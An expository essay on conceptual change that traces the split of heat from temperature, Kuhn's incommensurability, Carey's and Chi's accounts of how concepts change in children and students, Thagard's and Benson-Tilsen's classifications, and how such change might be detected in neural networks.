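# Detecting and modelling conceptual change in minds and machines

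## When does learning something new change a mind's concepts?

Conceptual change is a change in the concepts a mind thinks with, rather than in what it believes. Historians and philosophers of science study it in cases where one theory replaces another, developmental psychologists study it in children, and education researchers study it in students, many of whom finish a physics course with the same ideas they had when they started. Some computer scientists now look for something comparable in artificial neural networks.

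A concept is a unit of thought that lets a mind pick something out and reason about it. In *Science Education as Conceptual Change*, Carey (2000) treats concepts such as *heat*, *animal* and *weight* as roughly the size of single words, and beliefs such as "all animals die" as combinations of concepts. Someone who hears that aardvarks are mammals can infer that aardvarks bear live young, because *mammal* is linked to other concepts in their mind. A mind's concepts and the relations among them make up its conceptual system.

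Most learning leaves existing concepts unchanged. A cook who thought that salt lowers the boiling point of water, and learns that it raises it slightly, has revised a belief, but the concepts *salt*, *water* and *boiling point* stay the same. Learning can also add something without changing existing concepts, which is usually called enrichment. One of the standard examples comes from the philosopher and historian of science Thomas Kuhn. The discovery of Boyle's law, which relates the pressure of a gas to its volume, left the concepts of gas, pressure and volume unchanged. *The Incommensurability of Scientific Theories*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes Kuhn's views at length. Enrichment can even add new concepts, as when a toddler who knows *dog* learns *poodle* and *collie* without changing the concept *dog*. In conceptual change, by contrast, the concepts themselves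 or their organisation change. For example, one concept may split in two, or two may merge.

### How one notion of heat became two

The Accademia del Cimento, a small group of experimenters who worked in Florence from 1657 to 1667, had good sealed thermometers. Fenby (1987), in *Heat*, describes an experiment of 1667 in which they tried to determine "the degree of heat that keeps tin melted". They added melted tin to water and measured how far the water's temperature rose.

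This method seems odd to a modern reader because the experiment measures heat, while its stated aim sounds like measuring temperature. Tin melts at about 232 °C however much of it there is. But the warming of the water depends on how much heat passes into it from the tin, so twice as much tin will warm a large tub of water by about twice as many degrees.

Carey (1988) explains in *Conceptual Differences Between Children and Adults* that heat is extensive, meaning that the heat in two cups of water is the sum of the heat in each. Temperature is intensive, so it does not add up in this way. When a cup of water at 80 °F is mixed with a cup at 100 °F, the mixture is at 90 °F, not 180 °F. In modern notation, the heat needed to warm a body is *Q* = *mc*Δ*T*, where *m* is the body's mass, Δ*T* is the rise in temperature, and *c* depends on the material. The definitions of the two concepts also depend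 on each other, since a calorie is the heat that raises one gram of water by one degree centigrade.

Joseph Black, a chemist who worked on heat in Glasgow from 1756 to 1766, drew the distinction clearly. The Dutch physician Herman Boerhaave had held that equal volumes of any materials in equilibrium contain equal heat, because a thermometer gives the same reading in all of them. Black objected in lectures that this was "confounding the quantity of heat" with its "general strength or intensity". Fenby reports a measurement that shows why the difference mattered. Black mixed equal masses of boiling water, at 212 °F, and melting ice, at 32 °F, and got water at 50 °F. The hot water had cooled by 162 degrees, but the water from the ice had warmed by only 18. Enough heat to warm that much water by the remaining 144 degrees had melted the ice without changing the thermometer reading. Black called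 this latent heat. Anyone with a single concept of heat comes close to contradiction in describing this result, because they have to say that the ice took in a great deal of heat while its heat stayed the same.

A single phrase in the Florentines' writings is weak evidence that they had one concept where Black had two. They might have had only the concept of temperature and no concept of heat. They might also have had both concepts and wrongly believed that the two quantities always rise and fall together, in which case either could stand in for the other. Carey and the psychologist Marianne Wiser tried to rule out these readings by examining how the Academy's theory used the notion of heat. The heat of the Florentine texts had both causal strength and qualitative intensity, so it mixed features of the two modern quantities. The experimenters related this one variable, "degree of heat", to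 mechanical effects, and the context shows that it sometimes referred to temperature and sometimes to amount of heat. They never quantified the two separately or asked how one depended on the other, which was Black's question. Part of this argument rests on what the Florentines failed to do, so it is an interpretation and not a proof, but it is much stronger evidence than a count of words.

### Why the old sentences resist translation

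Suppose a Florentine had written that the degree of heat in a body melts tin, warms water and drives up the liquid in a thermometer. A translator who wants to preserve what the words refer to must use "temperature" for the melting, "amount of heat" for the warming and "temperature" again for the thermometer. Each part of the translation is correct, but it loses the original claim that one thing does all three. Kuhn, quoted by Carey, calls the result "a disjointed text". Coining a word for "heat or temperature" doesn't help either, because the word would not name a quantity. No one could use it to say what happens when two cups are poured together.

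Two conceptual systems are incommensurable when the beliefs of one cannot be expressed in the concepts of the other. The word comes from Greek mathematics, where it describes lengths with no common measure, such as the side and the diagonal of a square. In *Commensurability, Comparability, Communicability*, Kuhn recalled that he and the philosopher Paul Feyerabend both borrowed it in 1962 after having trouble interpreting old scientific texts. Kuhn's trouble had begun in the 1940s with Aristotle's physics, parts of which looked like nonsense until he saw that Aristotle's word for "motion" also covered growth, decay and changes of quality, with movement from place to place as one special case.

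Critics took incommensurability to mean that scientists cannot compare rival theories or choose between them rationally. Kuhn repeatedly denied this, and in later work he tied incommensurability more closely to the way a theory sorts things into kinds. Ptolemy's astronomy, for example, counts the sun as a planet but not the earth, while Copernicus's does the reverse. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kuhn came to hold that a historian bridges such a gap by learning the old vocabulary as a second language and keeping it separate from the new one. Many commentators have read this as a retreat from his bolder claims of 1962. McDowell (2025) disagrees, arguing that Kuhn's thesis was from the start about certain clusters of terms, not whole languages.

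Carey brought the local version of incommensurability into psychology. On this account, the Florentines and Black shared many concepts (water, tin, glass, weight), which is why a modern reader can work out what the Florentines were doing. Carey also assumes that differences between concepts lie on a continuum, with incommensurability at the far end. Much conceptual change falls well short of incommensurability.

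### Where the belief ends and the concept begins

The heat case is unusually clear, but often the same facts fit either description. In one of Carey's examples, a 4-year-old agreed that dogs have baby dogs and cats have baby cats but said, after long thought, that worms have "short worms". The child explained that babies are helpless creatures that need bigger ones to look after them. Carey reads this as a different concept of *baby*, centred on helplessness, whereas the adult concept is centred on reproduction. But Carey grants that a child with the adult concept and some strange beliefs about worms could have given the same answer.

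Scholars disagree in the same way over temperature itself. In the nineteenth century the kinetic theory explained temperature in terms of the motion of molecules, and physicists could then define it without mentioning thermometers. Feyerabend held that the kinetic theory's concept of temperature is incommensurable with that of earlier thermodynamics. *Scientific Cumulativity and Conceptual Change* (Norsen, 2010) concludes that the concept kept its meaning while physicists learned more about what they had been measuring all along. The two sides can agree on the history and still differ about what a concept's meaning is. Feyerabend thought it depends on the theory that uses the term, so a new theory brings a new meaning. For Norsen, a concept means the things it refers to, with all their characteristics, including undiscovered ones, and a definition is only a revisable summary of current knowledge.

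Norsen's argument weakens the Florentine example less than it may seem to. It concerns what happened to *temperature* after people had the concept. Norsen thinks that forming the concept probably required distinguishing temperature from heat, a process that ran from Francis Bacon in 1620 to Black. So a defender of stable meanings can accept that a new concept formed in this case.

Both simple positions have problems. If a concept is just its reference, it is hard to say what concept the Florentines had, because "degree of heat" did not pick out any one quantity. If everything a person infers with a concept is part of its meaning, then every new fact about heat changes the concept of heat, and belief revision can't be distinguished from conceptual change.

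### Carey's two factors

Carey, in *Précis of The Origin of Concepts*, draws on both sides and divides a concept's content into two parts. One is reference, which depends partly on facts outside the thinker's head, such as causal contact with the thing and how other speakers use the word. So a person who wrongly believes that arthritis can occur in muscles may still be thinking about arthritis, an example from the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science. The other part, which philosophers call narrow content, is a portion of the concept's inferential role, meaning the inferences that the concept supports. The rest of that role is just what the thinker happens to believe about the thing.

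The division seems fairly natural in the case of heat. When bodies combine, their heat adds up but their temperatures do not, and this difference plausibly helps make heat and temperature the concepts they are. A physicist could be wrong about how much heat melts a pound of ice, and later correct the figure, without any change of concept. Carey remarks that only a few relations among concepts separate the Florentine theory from the later caloric theory, which treated heat as a fluid, but that those few relations allow two concepts where there had been one.

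Nobody has a general rule for finding the few parts of a concept's role that fix its content. Carey offers one test for innate concepts, where the content-fixing part is whatever stays constant throughout development. She offers another for concepts that come from bootstrapping, a process in which a learner first picks up a symbol as a near-empty placeholder. There, the content-fixing part is whatever descends from the symbol's role at that early stage. The philosopher Eric Mandelbaum pointed out in a commentary that these are two separate criteria and that neither covers an everyday concept such as *fence*. Carey agreed, and replied that different kinds of concepts will probably need different solutions. Another philosopher, Edouard Machery, suggested treating as content-fixing whatever information comes to mind by default, in every context, when someone uses a concept. Carey doubted that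 any such information exists, citing Machery's own review of the experiments.

This is a gap in the theory, and Carey's reply is more a research programme than an answer. Researchers can still study particular cases. Gouvêa and Brigandt note in *Conceptual Change* that historians and philosophers of science have traced concepts such as *gene*, *electron* and *species* without first agreeing on what a concept is. But the gap does affect what counts as evidence. A changed belief will nearly always explain a single changed answer as well as a changed concept would, so Carey looks for a set of connected judgements that fit together one way before the change and another way after it.

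### What could count as a concept in a neural network

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a sentence, into an output by passing numbers through many layers of simple arithmetic. Training adjusts the network's weights, the stored numbers used in this arithmetic, to improve the outputs. No part of the trained network is labelled "concept", so researchers have to decide what to look for.

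Activations are the numbers a network computes internally while it processes an input. They vary with the input, even though the weights stay the same. In a large language model, each word or word fragment has its own list of activations at every layer, and one can picture this list as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions.

A feature is a direction or pattern in a network's activations that researchers take to stand for something. If sentences about temperature, and few others, push the activations along one direction, that direction may be the network's feature for temperature.

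A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read a concept from a network's activations. They might train it on activations for sentences about heat and sentences about temperature, then test whether it can sort new sentences correctly. If it can, the activations contain the distinction, though the network may not use it.

A checkpoint is a copy of a network saved at one moment during training. Researchers can run the same sentence through a series of checkpoints and compare the activations.

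Carey's two factors, reference and inferential role, apply to neural networks to some extent. A feature that responds to the right things has something like reference. Inferential role is harder to establish, and researchers have to alter the feature and see what else changes in the network's behaviour. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science instead draws on language models to understand human concepts. The models learn from which words occur together, and according to the entry, their success makes it more plausible that speakers of a language broadly share a set of inferential roles, which could then help to distinguish one concept from another.

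A network can change in two ways that are easy to confuse. Training changes the weights, and the effect lasts. For example, a later checkpoint may distinguish heat from temperature when an earlier one did not. Change within a context does not alter the weights. If a user explains the Florentine sense of "degree of heat" at the start of a conversation, the model's later activations for that phrase may differ because the explanation is now part of the input. This change does not carry over to a new conversation that lacks the explanation.

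Engineers use "concept drift" to mean a change in the data. A program that flags card fraud may have learned that a sudden run of online grocery orders is suspicious. If a lockdown leads many people to shop online, the right answer for the same input changes, and the program makes more mistakes although nothing inside it has changed. Engineers usually retrain the program on newer data, which may also change its features.

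## What kinds of conceptual change are there?

When Black separated heat from temperature, one concept became two. Conceptual systems also change in other ways, and psychologists, philosophers and at least one writer on AI alignment have tried to classify these changes. Their classifications overlap but differ, partly because some of these writers wanted to explain why certain lessons fail, while others wanted to explain how one scientific theory replaces another.

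### Assimilation and accommodation

The best-known early scheme comes from the psychologist Jean Piaget, who distinguished assimilation from accommodation. A person assimilates something new by interpreting it with the concepts they already have, and accommodates it by changing those concepts to fit. For example, a child who thinks that everything that moves is alive assimilates a car by calling it alive. The child accommodates later by changing the concept *alive* to include trees and exclude cars.

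In *Accommodation of a Scientific Conception* (1982), Posner, Strike and colleagues used Piaget's terms "assimilation" and "accommodation" to describe how students learn science, without adopting the rest of his theory. They thought students were likely to accommodate only if they were dissatisfied with their present concepts and found the new ones understandable, plausible and potentially useful.

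An observer can predict from this that a surprising experiment will usually leave a student's concepts unchanged. To change them, the student must first see why the result conflicts with what they think, and then care about removing the conflict. It is easier to avoid the conflict, for example by deciding that science has nothing to do with the real world. Posner and colleagues also expected accommodation to be slow, with false starts and reversals, so a student partway through may well answer one question in the old way and the next in the new.

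Two classes are too few for many purposes, though, because "accommodation" covers splitting a concept, merging two concepts and replacing a whole theory.

### What can happen to a single concept

Carey's finer classification includes differentiation, in which one concept splits into two or more. Besides heat and temperature, Carey cites Galileo, who divided a general notion of speed into average and instantaneous velocity. (A car that covers 60 miles in an hour has an average speed of 60 miles an hour, even though its instantaneous speed was zero whenever it stopped at traffic lights.) For Carey, differentiation is conceptual change only if the original concept drops out of use. The separation of heat and temperature qualifies because physicists after Black stopped using the Florentines' "degree of heat". A toddler who learns *poodle* and *collie* still has the concept *dog*, so this differentiation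 doesn't qualify.

Coalescence is the reverse. Aristotle treated natural motion, such as the fall of a stone, as fundamentally different from violent motion, such as the flight of a thrown stone. Galileo gave up the distinction. Carey thinks that children do something similar when they bring animals and plants together as living things. The child has to come to see animals and plants as alike in some basic way, not just learn a word that covers both, and this changes both concepts.

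A concept can also keep its place among other concepts while its structure changes. Before Newton, people thought of weight as a property of the object alone. Newton treated it as a relation between the object and another body, and on his account the same stone weighs less on the Moon than on Earth.

The last of Carey's types is a change in a concept's core, the properties that explain its other properties. For example, biological inheritance explains why members of a family look alike, but their resemblance doesn't explain inheritance. In the concept *baby*, reproduction replaces helplessness at the core, and being young then explains the helplessness. On the same account, the core of an animal kind shifts from how the animal looks and behaves to where it came from, so an older child should give more weight to an animal's parents than to its coat when deciding what kind of animal it is.

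Such changes should come in clusters. A child who is forming the concept *living thing* also has to work out what "not alive" means, because a dead dog, a stone and a unicorn are each not alive for a different reason. For Carey, old and new concepts are incommensurable when differentiations and coalescences happen together, so that neither set has counterparts in the other. If this account is right, a child's answers about life, death, babies and bodies should change over roughly the same years.

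Carey's distinction between enrichment and conceptual change also implies that some people might know as much about animals as a typical ten-year-old without having a ten-year-old's grasp of life and death. Johnson and Carey (1998) tested this prediction in *Knowledge Enrichment and Conceptual Change in Folkbiology*. Their opponents held that children reach adult biology by enrichment alone, in which case anyone with that much knowledge should also have the corresponding grasp of life and death.

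Johnson and Carey looked for such people among those with Williams syndrome, a genetic condition in which people usually have mild to moderate intellectual disability but a strong vocabulary. They gave two sets of tasks to ten participants whose average verbal mental age was 11 years 5 months. One set drew on knowledge that a preschooler's concepts can accommodate, such as the names of animals and which things have which bodily properties. The other required the later concepts, including death and the idea that people are one kind of animal among many. The participants did as well on the first set as children with an average mental age of nearly 11, but only as well on the second as a group of six-year-olds.

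For example, a 21-year-old woman with the syndrome had read several vampire novels and could describe what vampires do at night. When someone asked her why, she thought for a long time and answered: "Vampires must have an inordinate fondness for necks." She knew many facts about vampires but apparently had no notion of a creature between life and death that feeds on blood.

The experiment is small. Johnson and Carey matched the demands of the two sets of tasks, which weakens the objection that the second set only required harder reasoning with the same concepts. But they also thought that conceptual change depends on analytic skills that Williams syndrome impairs, so their result can't cleanly separate a lack of concepts from a lack of those skills.

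### Why some corrections fail

In *Three Types of Conceptual Change* (2008), the psychologist Michelene Chi distinguished students who only need to add missing knowledge from students whose ideas conflict with what they are supposed to learn. She called all learning of the second kind conceptual change. Her use of the term is broader than Carey's because it includes correcting a single false belief.

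Belief revision is the easiest of Chi's three types of conceptual change. Many students, for example, think the heart puts oxygen into the blood, when the lungs do. Chi reports a study of twelve eighth-grade students who between them had 31 stable false beliefs about the circulation. When a text directly contradicted such a belief, the students corrected it 71% of the time.

The second type is mental-model transformation. A mental model is a set of beliefs coherent enough for a person to simulate mentally and predict what will happen. About half the students in Chi's studies had a "single-loop" model, in which blood goes from the heart to the body and back. The correct model has two loops, one through the lungs and one through the rest of the body. Five of eight students with the single-loop model moved to the correct one after reading a passage and explaining it to themselves.

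A student can learn a lot without making this move. For example, a student with the single-loop model who is told that the right side of the heart pumps blood to the lungs may suppose that the blood delivers oxygen there, as it does everywhere else. The student has then learned a new fact but kept the same model. Among 22 students with the single-loop model, the number of correct beliefs about circulation ranged from 5 to 35, so counting correct beliefs would have been a poor way to tell which model a student had.

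Chi's third type is categorical shift, which moves a concept from one basic category to another. Her categories differ in which descriptions make sense for their members. "The glass is green" could be true, even if the glass is in fact clear, but "the baseball game is green" couldn't be, because a game is a process and processes have no colour. Students often treat heat as a substance, and say that coldness flows out of ice into water. Their mistake is to think of heat or coldness as something an object can contain, so it doesn't help much to tell them that ice contains no cold substance, since they may just wonder what other substance it contains.

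Even students who think of heat flow as a process tend to imagine the wrong kind. They look for something that travels from hot to cold, whereas the flow is the overall result of countless collisions in which faster molecules speed up slower ones. Chi illustrates the difference with aeroplanes and geese, which both fly in a V. A lead pilot tells the other pilots where to fly, while the geese form a V without any bird arranging it, because each seeks the easiest air. Many students have no category for processes of the second kind, so a teacher has to build one before they can put heat flow into it.

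An observer can use this scheme to predict which kind of teaching will work. Contradiction should correct a false belief, and enough well-chosen contradictions should usually repair a mental model, but they shouldn't help with a category mistake. In an experiment by Law and Ogborn that Chi describes, a student wrote a computer program to express her ideas about motion. She patched a rule whenever the program gave an answer she didn't expect, but after many patches she still assumed that every motion needs something to supply its force.

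A category shift isn't always hard. Children readily accept that whales are mammals because they already have the category *mammal*. So a shift is predicted to be hard when the learner doesn't know it is needed or has no category to shift to. In 2008 Chi knew of no study that had tested teaching aimed directly at the category. It is also circular to say that a misconception resists correction because it is a category mistake, if the resistance is the only evidence of the mistake. The test of which sentences make sense to a student would provide separate evidence.

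### Thagard's nine degrees

The philosopher Paul Thagard took his cases from scientific revolutions. In his 1992 account, a conceptual system is a network whose links record, for example, that a canary is a kind of bird or that a beak is part of a bird. Changes to the network then form a rough scale from mild to severe. Bozdag and De Benedetto (2022), in *Taking Up Thagard’s Challenge*, go through the scale with examples. They merge the second and third degrees, which Thagard kept apart:

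1. Adding an instance: that blob in the distance is a whale.
2. Adding a weak rule: whales can be found in the Arctic Ocean.
3. Adding a strong rule, which does more work in solving problems: whales eat sardines.
4. Adding a part: whales have spleens.
5. Adding a kind: a dolphin is a kind of whale.
6. Adding a concept, such as *narwhal* or *sound wave*.
7. Collapsing a distinction, as when Darwin gave up the sharp line between species and varieties.
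8. Moving a branch of the hierarchy, as when Darwin placed humans among the animals.
9. Switching trees, which means changing the principle that organises the hierarchy. Darwin replaced classification by form with classification by descent.

Thagard thought that formal theories of belief revision, which describe how to add and withdraw beliefs without contradiction, could handle only new instances and rules, so he classed the other six degrees as conceptual change. He therefore counted much smaller changes as conceptual than Carey did. For her, learning that whales have spleens would be plain enrichment. Examples from physics make his reason clearer. A passage from his book, reproduced on the International Society for the Systems Sciences page *Conceptual Changes (Thagard)*, describes the discoveries of molecules, atoms and subatomic particles as additions of new parts. It also describes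 Carey's coalescence as the addition of a higher kind that links two things, which omits her requirement that the two original concepts change as well.

The scale suggests how far the effects of a change will spread. Adding a new instance affects little else, but reclassifying humans as animals raises the question of whether anything a person believes about animals in general also applies to humans.

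Tree switching is the hardest to see from outside. Bozdag and De Benedetto's formal model represents the other eight degrees but omits this one, because it is a change in how someone interprets the hierarchy. A naturalist might classify sparrows under *bird* both before and after the switch. The difference would appear when the naturalist had to decide whether to group two animals that looked alike but had separate ancestries.

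### Novelty in any mind

All these schemes deal with human learners or scientists. In 2023 Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who writes on AI alignment and posts as TsviBT, proposed one for minds in general. He classifies novelty, by which he means any understanding that a mind acquires and didn't already have in fully explicit form, including skills and ordinary facts as well as concepts. He asks how the new understanding relates to the mind's existing system, meaning the network of relations among its elements.

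Endosystemic novelty fits into a system by connecting to the existing elements in much the way that they connect to one another. A new word in a language is analogous, as is a new function in a computer program. The novelty needn't be something a person can put into words. For example, the sequence of movements you use to lock your front door fits in among your other skills, though you may never have described it.

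Diasystemic novelty consists of many shifts in existing elements or relations throughout a system, which together add up to something coherent. In language, it is like a change in grammar, which alters how speakers combine words they already had. In programming, it is like rewriting a whole program in a different style that brings out its underlying structure. Benson-Tilsen also gives the example of algebra. Mathematicians once wrote equations out in words, and writing them in symbols, as in *x*² − *x* + 1 = 0, was a new way of doing mathematics in general.

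In parasystemic novelty, a new subsystem develops alongside the rest of the mind. Its parts are closely connected to one another but only loosely connected to everything else. Scientific jargon and dialects relate to the wider language in this way. A programmer does something similar when using a library, which is ready-made code for some purpose, and especially when modifying it.

Ectosystemic novelty is hardly integrated at all. The mind accesses it through a narrow connection, as speakers of different languages might deal with each other, or as a program might exchange messages with a separate system. Benson-Tilsen's most abstract example is Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction that considers every computable way of predicting a sequence and gives more weight to the simpler ones that have succeeded so far. Each new predictor is compared with the others but not otherwise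 integrated with them.

He explains the first two classes with a geometrical analogy. Endosystemic novelty is like a step along one of the basis vectors of a space, the directions in which its axes point. Diasystemic novelty is like a step along a vector that has a positive dot product with many of them. (The dot product of two vectors is what you get by multiplying their matching entries and adding the results.)

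In two dimensions, for example, suppose one number describes how a person judges medical tests and another describes how they judge gossip. The person starts at (3, 2), learns how often a particular test gives a false alarm, and moves to (4, 2). The step is (1, 0). Its dot product is 1 with the first basis vector, (1, 0), and 0 with the second, (0, 1), so only the person's judgement of medical tests has changed.

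Suppose instead that the person picks up a general habit of asking how likely the evidence would be if the claim were false. This might be a step of (0.6, 0.8), to (3.6, 2.8). The step is as long as before, since 0.6² + 0.8² = 1, but its dot products with the two basis vectors are 0.6 and 0.8, so both judgements change. In a space of a hundred dimensions, a step of the same length spread evenly would change each number by only 0.1, so an observer who followed one judgement at a time could easily miss it.

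The analogy has limits. The distinction makes sense only relative to the elements a mind already uses, because one can always rotate the axes of a space so that a given step lies along one of them. Also, a hundred small, unrelated shifts would not be diasystemic novelty, because they would not combine into a larger change.

Benson-Tilsen describes the four terms as overlapping regions in a space of possibilities, and defines them mainly by analogy and example. For example, when a language slowly borrows a few foreign words, the novelty is endosystemic. Heavier influence may alter the language throughout, or a foreign language may replace it, and there is no obvious point at which one case becomes the next. An idea can also belong to different classes at different times, for instance if it begins as an ordinary addition and later changes how a person thinks about everything else.

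So an observer would have to ask how much of each kind of novelty is present. Endosystemic novelty should have local effects that follow familiar patterns. Diasystemic novelty should appear as a consistent shift across many tasks. With parasystemic novelty, a person should reason fluently inside the new domain and much as before outside it. Removing a piece of ectosystemic novelty should change little else in the mind.

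### One case under every scheme

The move from Newton's physics to Einstein's is a favourite example of conceptual change. In Newton's physics, time and the length of a rod are the same for all observers. Einstein's special theory of relativity, published in 1905, assumes that the laws of nature are the same for all observers in uniform motion and that they all measure the same speed for light in empty space. It follows that observers in relative motion disagree about lengths, durations and which distant events happen at the same time. If a metre rod flies past you lengthwise at 60% of the speed of light, you will measure its length as √(1 − 0.6²) = 0.8 metres.

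Posner and colleagues interviewed students and instructors in an introductory physics course about special relativity. One student had worked through a problem in which two clocks showed different times, but still held that time "only goes at one rate". She compared the difference to potential energy, whose value depends on which height you call zero. A tutor accepted that moving rods shorten, but explained the shortening as a matter of perception. He thought that a person travelling with the rod had "a little more right to say what is really happening". In Piaget's terms, both had assimilated Einstein's theory into their Newtonian ideas, although the tutor could talk about relativity fluently.

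The change seems much larger when viewed as a relation between two theories. Masterton, Zenker and Gärdenfors (2016), in *Using conceptual spaces to exhibit conceptual continuity through scientific theory change*, model the concepts behind a physical theory as a space whose dimensions are quantities such as position, time and mass. They distinguish five types of change to such a space. From mildest to most severe, a change can affect the theory's special laws, the importance of a dimension, the geometry, the grouping of dimensions, or the list of dimensions. Relativity involves all five. For example, it joins space and time into one four-dimensional domain with a new geometry, and it adds the energy that a body has at rest. They find only two of the five in quantum mechanics and conclude, against common opinion, that it is conceptually closer to Newtonian mechanics than relativity is. They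 concede that their order of severity rests only on plausibility.

Benson-Tilsen doubts that the arrival of modern physics is a system-wide shift for most people. They have an intuitive physics of everyday objects, and perhaps also Newtonian mechanics, relativity and quantum mechanics. The ideas within each of these are much more closely connected to each other than to ideas in the others, and each still has its own uses. On this view, relativity is mostly parasystemic. This is plausible because people don't need relativity to deal with everyday objects. Even at the speed of an airliner, it changes lengths by less than one part in a trillion.

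In the table below, the entries for Chi and Thagard apply their definitions to the case and are not their own verdicts.

| Scheme | The move from Newton to Einstein | What an observer should expect |
|---|---|---|
| Piaget's terms, as used by Posner and colleagues | Accommodation if the learner gives up absolute time, otherwise assimilation | A learner who only assimilates may apply the formulas correctly and still treat the shortening as an appearance |
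| Carey | A move between incommensurable systems, whose core concepts stand in different relations | Answers about length, time and simultaneity change together |
| Chi | A categorical shift, if quantities that depend on the observer count as a separate category | Correcting one statement at a time leaves absolute time in place |
| Thagard | At least the sixth degree, for new concepts such as spacetime, and arguably the eighth, since length moves from the fixed properties of a body to its relations with observers | Many other judgements about moving bodies need revision |
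| Masterton and colleagues | All five types of change | Some quantities in the new theory, such as rest energy, have no counterpart in the old |
| Benson-Tilsen | Parasystemic for most people | Everyday reasoning goes on as before, and relativity comes into play only for certain problems |

Much of the disagreement arises because the claims are about changes in different systems. Carey's remark about relativity and the count by Masterton and colleagues concern theories, while Benson-Tilsen is thinking of a person who has learned the new theory and kept the old ones. One person can hold two incommensurable theories, much as one person can know two languages. A physicist who works on relativity every day may be different, but Benson-Tilsen's claim is only about most people.

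The interviews also suggest a case that his description leaves out. The tutor distorted relativity by connecting it with his Newtonian picture, rather than keeping the two separate. His answers to standard problems might look the same either way, so an observer would have to ask him what he thinks the shortening of the rod is.

### What is it that changes?

The education researchers Andrea diSessa and Bruce Sherin had a more basic objection to most of this work. In *What changes in conceptual change?* (1998), they argued that one can't list the ways concepts change without first saying what a concept is. They took Carey's work as their main example because they considered it among the best in the field.

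The claim that *animal* and *plant* coalesce into *living thing* means something different under each theory of concepts. If a concept is a set of instances, coalescence is the union of two sets. But many psychologists have thought of a concept as a prototype, a mental representation of a typical member, which would explain why people find a robin a better example of a bird than a chicken. It is hard to say what the merged prototype of a dog and a fern would be. If instead a concept is a position in a web of relations, coalescence must be some complicated rearrangement of the web. diSessa and Sherin could not tell which theory Carey had in mind.

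diSessa and Sherin also doubted that researchers can recognise a concept. In one experiment, Carey told six-year-olds that dogs and flowers have something called golgi. The children sometimes said that inanimate objects have it too, and she concluded that they lacked the concept *living thing*. diSessa and Sherin asked how anyone knows that even adults have a single mental structure for recognising living things. We have a phrase for the task, but several hidden structures without names might carry it out. Treating every word as a concept doesn't help, because children learn many words a week. Conceptual change would then be easy and constant, but the term was meant to pick out learning that is deep and difficult.

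Similar doubts arise over a well-known study by David Trowbridge and Lillian McDermott. Physics students watched two balls roll along parallel tracks. One kept a constant speed, while the other began faster, slowed down on an incline and was overtaken. When asked whether the balls ever had the same speed, many students picked the moments when one ball passed the other. Trowbridge and McDermott took this as a sign that the students had not fully differentiated position from speed. They may be right, but a student who had both concepts could give the same answer by seizing on the passing as the most visible event.

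Another complaint is that researchers use the word "concept" for things as varied as *dog*, *force* and *number*. Recognising a dog is very different from working out the forces on a bridge, so there may be no single account of how all three are acquired or changed.

The same criticism applies to the other schemes in different degrees. Posner and colleagues say in a footnote that they use "commitments", "concepts" and "conceptions" interchangeably. Benson-Tilsen speaks of a mind's "elements" and leaves open what they are. Thagard is the most explicit because he defines his nodes and links well, but an observer still has to find out which nodes a given mind contains. Carey's later two-factor account of content is a partial answer.

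Some of the predictions hold up without a theory of concepts. Students corrected most of their false beliefs about blood circulation after reading text that contradicted them, but they keep their ideas about heat and force through years of lessons. The results for Williams syndrome likewise show that people can have one kind of knowledge without the other. The criticism counts against the stronger claim that a particular concept in a particular mind has split or merged.

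diSessa and Sherin wanted to replace the single notion of a concept with several more exact ones. Their first candidate is the coordination class, a systematic set of strategies for getting a certain kind of information from the world. They worked it out for physical quantities and used it to analyse interviews with a student who was struggling with *force*. They did not offer it as an account of *dog*.

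## Can a mind acquire concepts it could not previously express?

diSessa and Sherin complained that researchers report changes in concepts without saying what a concept is. Carey comes closest to meeting the complaint in her work on how children learn to count, where she lists the ways a toddler can represent number and says what each one leaves out. The same work is her answer to an argument that nobody can learn a truly new concept.

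### Fodor's argument

The philosopher Jerry Fodor published the argument in 1975. Carey, in *On Learning New Primitives in the Language of Thought* (2014), gives it in a version by another philosopher, Georges Rey, which runs roughly as follows:

1. All learning consists of confirming hypotheses.
2. A learner can state a hypothesis about a new concept only by combining, with the help of logic, concepts they already have.
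3. Most concepts that we express with one simple word, such as *dog*, are not combinations of other concepts.
4. So anyone who learned *dog* would have to test a hypothesis that already contained *dog*, which means that nobody learns it.

The first two premises alone imply that learning never adds expressive power, the range of thoughts a conceptual system can express. Someone who has the concepts *unmarried* and *man* can combine them into *bachelor*, but they could already think about unmarried men. The third premise leads to a stranger conclusion, that concepts such as *dog* and *cancer* are innate. Carey puts the number of such concepts in the Oxford English Dictionary at over 500,000.

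Carey accepts the third premise and rejects the other two. She points out that animals often learn without testing hypotheses. Indigo buntings migrate by the stars, but evolution is unlikely to have given them a fixed picture of the northern sky, because the star nearest to north changes over thousands of years. A nestling watches the sky turn and stores the pattern of stars around the centre of rotation. When experimenters raised buntings in a planetarium whose sky turned around some other point, the birds later treated that point as north. A bunting doesn't compare several candidates for north, or build the idea of north out of simpler ideas.

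She thinks people acquire many concepts about as easily. Someone who sees a kangaroo for the first time can store what it looks like and form the concept of *the same kind of animal as that one*. They don't need a definition, and anything they believe about kangaroos could be wrong. The new concept adds expressive power because they couldn't think about kangaroos before. But this person already had the general idea of a kind of animal, and the bunting already had a use for a representation of north. It is harder to see how anyone could acquire a concept without already having a general idea it falls under or a use for it.

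### Why a toddler cannot think of exactly ten

Carey finds three systems in early childhood that represent something about number. One keeps track of individual objects. An infant who watches two crackers go into a bucket holds two symbols in mind, one for each cracker, and can match them against what comes out. The system has no symbol for the number two, and it lets infants track at most three objects.

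Another system estimates the size of a set. People and many animals can tell 10 dots from 20 at a glance, but not 10 from 11, because their ability to tell two numbers apart depends on the ratio between them. Every value in this system is approximate, so it cannot represent exactly one or the addition of exactly one.

Toddlers also learn words and endings that express quantity, such as "a", "some" and the plural "-s". Some languages have special forms for two or three things, but grammars stop marking exact numbers at about three. Object tracking and grammar therefore cannot represent a number as large as ten, and estimation can represent it only approximately.

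Soon after their second birthday, American middle-class children can recite the first few number words while pointing to objects one by one. According to Carey, they take another year and a half to two years to learn what counting means. The usual test is the Give-a-Number task, in which an experimenter asks a child for particular numbers of objects. A "one"-knower gives one object when asked for one, and a handful when asked for any larger number. About seven to nine months later the child also gets "two" right, and then "three" and sometimes "four". At about three and a half, children stop learning the meanings of number words one at a time and can count out any number in their list. Psychologists call them cardinal-principle knowers, because they understand that the last word of a count gives the size of the set.

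The online version from UC San Diego scores a child as knowing a number if they give it correctly at least two times out of three, and don't wrongly give it for some other number more than two-thirds of the time. A child who succeeds with one, two and four but fails with three counts as a "two"-knower.

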